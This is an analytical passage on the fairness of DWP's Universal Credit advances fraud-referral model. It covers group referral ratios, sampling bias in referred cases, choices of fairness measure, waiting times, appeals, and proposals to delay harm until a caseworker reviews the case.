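DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, gives referral figures by group. It compares each group with a larger one on how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely a caseworker was to refuse a referred request. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal after referral | DWP's reading |
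|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
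| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying than the figure of 49, because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers then refused them little more than half as often.

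Requests that a caseworker approved after a referral had a median payment delay of one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control stopped. The delay was the same for requests referred by other fraud controls. The National Audit Office adds that people have to find and send extra evidence, a burden that falls most heavily on the groups the model refers too often.

DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. Its reasons were that a person always makes the decision, that the delay is short, and that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

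DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects. It had too little data on the other eight: sex, race, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Universal Credit applicants can answer optional equality questions, but fewer than 70% of those the model referred had given usable answers. DWP won't analyse a characteristic below that level, so it couldn't study combinations such as older women either.

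The assessment also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is misleading because the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality. The 2.27 ratio is therefore relevant to a claim of indirect discrimination, though it combines people from every country outside the UK into one group.

An office with the same gap in its data could survey 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and keep following up until most of them answer. This would cost less than following up with everyone, and a small sample with a high response rate is more useful than a large one with a low rate. The office should include extra applicants from the group it referred, or the sample may contain too few of them to compare.

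### The critics and the monitoring authority

DWP had already analysed the model's fairness in February 2024 but did not publish the results. In its annual accounts, it said only that they raised no "immediate concerns". The Public Law Project then obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities for every characteristic DWP examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

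The Public Law Project had argued even earlier that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and some nationalities, and that DWP wouldn't explain how it would decide whether a model was fair. The 2025 figures support the claim about older people and are consistent with the claim about nationality. They don't support the claim about disability, because people who reported an illness were much less likely to be sent to a caseworker. However, reporting an illness is not the same as being legally disabled.

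The campaign group Big Brother Watch went further in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, calling on the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. A pause would have been fairly cheap. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to a committee of MPs, the department's most senior official (Schofield, 2025) put the model's direct savings at less than 5 million pounds over three years, or under 140,000 pounds a month, from about 7,000 refused requests. A pause could cost more than that, because fraudsters might notice that screening had stopped. DWP used to verify everyone's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance, and going back to that would delay far more people than the model does.

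The small savings also weaken the department's claim that the model is proportionate, as Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project says in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). DWP can't say whether the savings exceed the cost of the model, because it doesn't separate that cost from its other spending on data analysis. Trendall also quotes Amnesty International's warning that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

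The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) had criticised the Home Office over delays for EU citizens, but it viewed DWP more favourably. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports its findings of August 2026. After a visit and a look at classified data, the IMA was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. It concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage and took no further action.

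A model that leaves out nationality can still refer some nationalities more often, because other facts about a claim can correlate with nationality. The example office's rule ignores group membership and still refers group B three times as often. The authority may have seen separate figures for EU citizens that justify its conclusion, but nobody outside it can check.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The answer distinguishes an investigation from a caseworker's review, but the difference matters little to someone whose payment is on hold during either.

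Trendall reported that an assessment of the model's effectiveness would include details of the retraining. DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The 2025 ratios describe the model before retraining, so they shouldn't be used to describe the current one.

### Why referred cases alone mislead

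An office learns the most about the people it refers, because a caseworker looks into their cases. If it refers one group more often, it will find more fraud in that group even if fraud is equally common in every group.

Suppose the example office adds a fraud screen like DWP's, and 2% of applications in each group are false. The office doesn't know that rate, and has a caseworker check a random tenth of the applications that the screen lets through.

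| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Referred by the screen | 400 | 300 |
| False claims found among them | 40 | 30 |
| Found, as a share of all applications | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Let through by the screen | 7,600 | 1,700 |
| Random checks | 760 | 170 |
| False claims found by random checks | 12 | 1 |
| Estimated total of false claims | 160 | 40 |
| Estimated share of all applications | 2% | 2% |

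The referrals alone make group B look three times as fraudulent as group A. A caseworker finds 10% of referred claims to be false in both groups, so that comparison reveals nothing either. The random checks correct the picture:

estimated false claims = those found among referrals + (those found by random checks ÷ share checked).

For group A this is 40 + 12/0.10 = 160, and for group B, 30 + 1/0.10 = 40. The screen therefore catches 75% of false claims in group B but only 25% in group A. If the office retrained its model on the referred cases alone, the model could learn to refer even more claims from group B.

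One false claim in 170 checks is very little evidence, and the screen could have missed anywhere from almost none to about 55 false claims in group B. An office could check one in a hundred applications each month for 4,650 euros and combine ten months of results, but it would need to check a larger share of group B to reach a firm conclusion about that group. It should then weight each group's results to account for the share it sampled.

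Weighting matters when an office samples some cases more heavily than others. DWP reports that caseworkers refuse the model's referrals at 2.9 times the rate for a random sample, which combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk, its refusal rate would be at least half that of the referrals, and the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP probably means that it sampled the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample resemble all requests.

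Even then, the public can't tell from a ratio of 2.9 how many honest people the model refers. If caseworkers would refuse 1% of all requests, they refuse 2.9% of the model's referrals, so the 7,000 refusals came from about 241,000 referrals and about 234,000 people would have been held up for no reason. If they would refuse 10% of all requests, they refuse 29% of the model's referrals, so the refusals came from only about 24,000 referrals and about 17,000 people would have been held up for no reason. DWP should publish the refusal rate, because it would help the public judge the model and fraudsters would learn almost nothing from it.

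DWP counts a referral as correct whenever the caseworker refuses the request, so a referral could count as correct even if the applicant was honest but couldn't find a document in time. If caseworkers are harsher on non-UK nationals, the model will also look more accurate for that group than it is. A second caseworker should therefore re-examine a sample of refusals.

Random checks should ideally start before a model affects anyone. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The department already picks some claims for review at random to look for new kinds of error. It could score those claims with the new model, without acting on the scores, to see which groups the model would have selected and how often it would have been right.

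### Measure what a referral does to people

Random checks show how accurate the routes are, but the office also needs to know whether a referral itself affects what happens to people, for instance by leading them to give up. To find out, it can compare applicants just below the threshold with those just above it, as with approval rates.

Random checks complicate the comparison slightly, because some people above the threshold also go to a caseworker. Suppose the example office refers everyone just below 0.90 and a random 10% of those just above it. Of 500 applicants on each side, 7.5% withdraw below the line and 3% above it. The office should calculate

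effect of referral = difference in withdrawals ÷ difference in referral rates.

That gives 4.5 ÷ 0.90 = 5 percentage points, give or take about 3. Of every 100 people near the line whom the office refers, about five give up because of the referral. If most of them were entitled to the benefit, those withdrawals are wrongful refusals that never appear in the error rate.

Applicants' chances can also change gradually with the model's confidence. Suppose the approval rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 of confidence, whichever route a case takes. If the office compares everyone between 0.85 and 0.90 with everyone between 0.90 and 0.95, the groups' average confidence differs by about 0.05, which alone creates a gap of about 5 points in their approval rates. To account for this, analysts fit a line to the results on each side of 0.90 and compare the two lines at that point.

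The comparison fails if applicants can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people near the threshold have an adviser and never withdraw, while 5% of the other 800 withdraw whether or not they are referred. If people fall on either side by chance, 4% withdraw on each side. If the advisers get all 200 clients above the threshold and the other 800 split evenly, 20 of 600 people withdraw above it (3.3%) and 20 of 400 below it (5%). Referral then appears to increase withdrawals even though it has no effect, so the density test for bunching has to come first.

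Advisers can't distort a comparison based on random checks, because nobody can influence the draw. The office can compare the 10% it referred at random with the 90% it didn't refer. This shows how a referral affects people the machine is sure about, and the comparison at the threshold shows how it affects people in borderline cases.

### The measure can decide the verdict

An auditor checking whether a rule is fair has to choose what should be equal. The table applies three tests to the example office with its retrained model. The office leaves group A as it is and has three options for group B.

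| | Group A | B: threshold of 0.90 | B: threshold of 0.80 | B: 0.90, with a 7.5-day queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 15% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions on either route | 2.75% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Average wait | 4.5 days | 18 days | 12 days | 4.5 days |

Lowering group B's threshold brings the referral rates closer together but pushes the error rates further apart. Adding staff so that group B's cases take 7.5 days instead of 30 makes the average waits equal but doesn't change the referral or error rates. An auditor checking only waiting times would pass the last option, while one checking only referral rates would fail it as badly as the first option.

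A benefits office should usually give most weight to wrongful refusals, then to waiting times. Referrals matter because of the wait, paperwork and decision that follow, so the referral rate is mainly a warning sign. The rate deserves more weight when the referral is itself a burden, as with a fraud check.

Whether a difference between groups counts as notable can depend on which ratio an office calculates. If an office refers 20% of one group and 15% of another, the ratio of referral rates is 1.33, which DWP would call notable. The machine settles the other 80% and 85% of cases, and the ratio of those rates is 0.94, which DWP would not call notable. An office should choose which ratio to use before it sees the results, and report the difference in percentage points alongside it.

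DWP's assessment shows how much the choice matters. The department says the model should refer each group at a rate that matches the group's fraud rate. If it does, caseworkers should refuse about the same share of referrals in each group. The model passes that test for non-UK nationals, with a ratio of 0.97, but clearly fails it for couples, because caseworkers refuse referred couples only a quarter as often as referred single claimants.

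But DWP treats the couples' result as good and the non-UK nationals' as a problem. It checks whether the two ratios point in the same direction, and for couples both are below 1. This is a poor test because a model could pass it by referring a group slightly less often than others, even if it was nearly always wrong about that group.

Non-UK nationals still have grounds for complaint. Reviews ended in refusal about equally often in both groups, so non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to go through a review that ended in approval. The model would therefore pass an audit of how often its referrals are right but fail one of how often honest people are referred. The second measure seems more important because the screen holds back money people need for bills.

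The share of refusals is also an average over everyone above the threshold, so it can differ between groups because one has more extreme scores, even if borderline requests carry the same risk in both. The gap for couples is still large enough to investigate.

### Watch the slowest cases

DWP reports a median delay of one day, which is reassuring about the typical person but not about those who wait longest. If 60 of 100 people wait one day and the other 40 wait ten, the median is still one day, and the average is 4.6. DWP also left out people whose requests it refused, and didn't publish delays by group. An office should report the wait that 95% of people in each group stay under.

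It should also count cases that are still open. Suppose caseworkers have decided 800 of group B's 900 referrals after an average of 20 days, and the other 100 people have been waiting for 90 days. A report on completed cases alone would show an average wait of 20 days, but the average across all 900 is already almost 28 days and rising. Tracking the oldest open cases every week would also have revealed the example office's 5% staff shortage long before it added 12 days to the wait.

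Reversals on appeal are useful evidence of wrongful refusals, but only some people appeal. Suppose caseworkers refuse 100 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals | 20 | 5 |
| Successful appeals | 10 | 4 |
| Reversals as a share of refusals | 10% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 50% | 80% |

The first percentage suggests that caseworkers treat group B better, and the second suggests the opposite. Neither percentage is conclusive, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. The office should have a second caseworker look at a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

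Applicants have the ordinary right to appeal DWP's decisions on advances, with no separate process for cases the model referred. This is enough for applicants if the department's log links each appeal to the reason for the referral. Without that link, the department would see only the total number of successful appeals and could not identify a rise among people the model referred.

The report should list withdrawals separately, because an office that closes a file when someone stops answering may count it as a resolved case, or even as prevented fraud. Phoning 50 people who withdrew each quarter would show whether they found work, discovered that they didn't qualify, or couldn't face another request for documents.

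### Pause the harm until someone has looked

Roney Lima do Nascimento proposes that harmful consequences should normally wait until a person has reviewed the case. DWP currently does the reverse, stopping the payment before the review. A day's delay may be bearable, but someone who needs an advance has little else to live on, and a week without it could mean missed rent.

Whether DWP could afford to pay advances before reviewing them depends on the refusal rate, which it hasn't published. The average advance is about 570 pounds. If caseworkers refuse 2.9% of the model's referrals, paying everyone before the review would put about 17 pounds per referral at risk. If they refuse 29%, about 165 pounds would be at risk, and many of those who took the money would be hard to find again. Sparing honest people the delay might be worth risking 17 pounds per referral, but probably not 165.

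A cheaper compromise would be to hold a referred payment for three working days and then release it unless a caseworker had found a reason to stop it. With a median delay of one day, most honest applicants would be paid before this deadline. It would protect those who would otherwise wait longest and give managers a reason to keep the queue short. Attackers might flood the queue so that false requests reach the deadline unreviewed. The office should therefore be able to suspend the deadline for suspicious clusters, such as 40 requests that name the same bank account.

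The office should keep paying existing benefits and pause any related deadlines until the review is over. It has to tell applicants whether they might have to repay the money, because someone who fears a debt of 800 euros may not dare to spend it. The weekly report should list every case in which a payment stopped or a deadline passed before a caseworker had opened the file, with the name of the manager who has to fix it.
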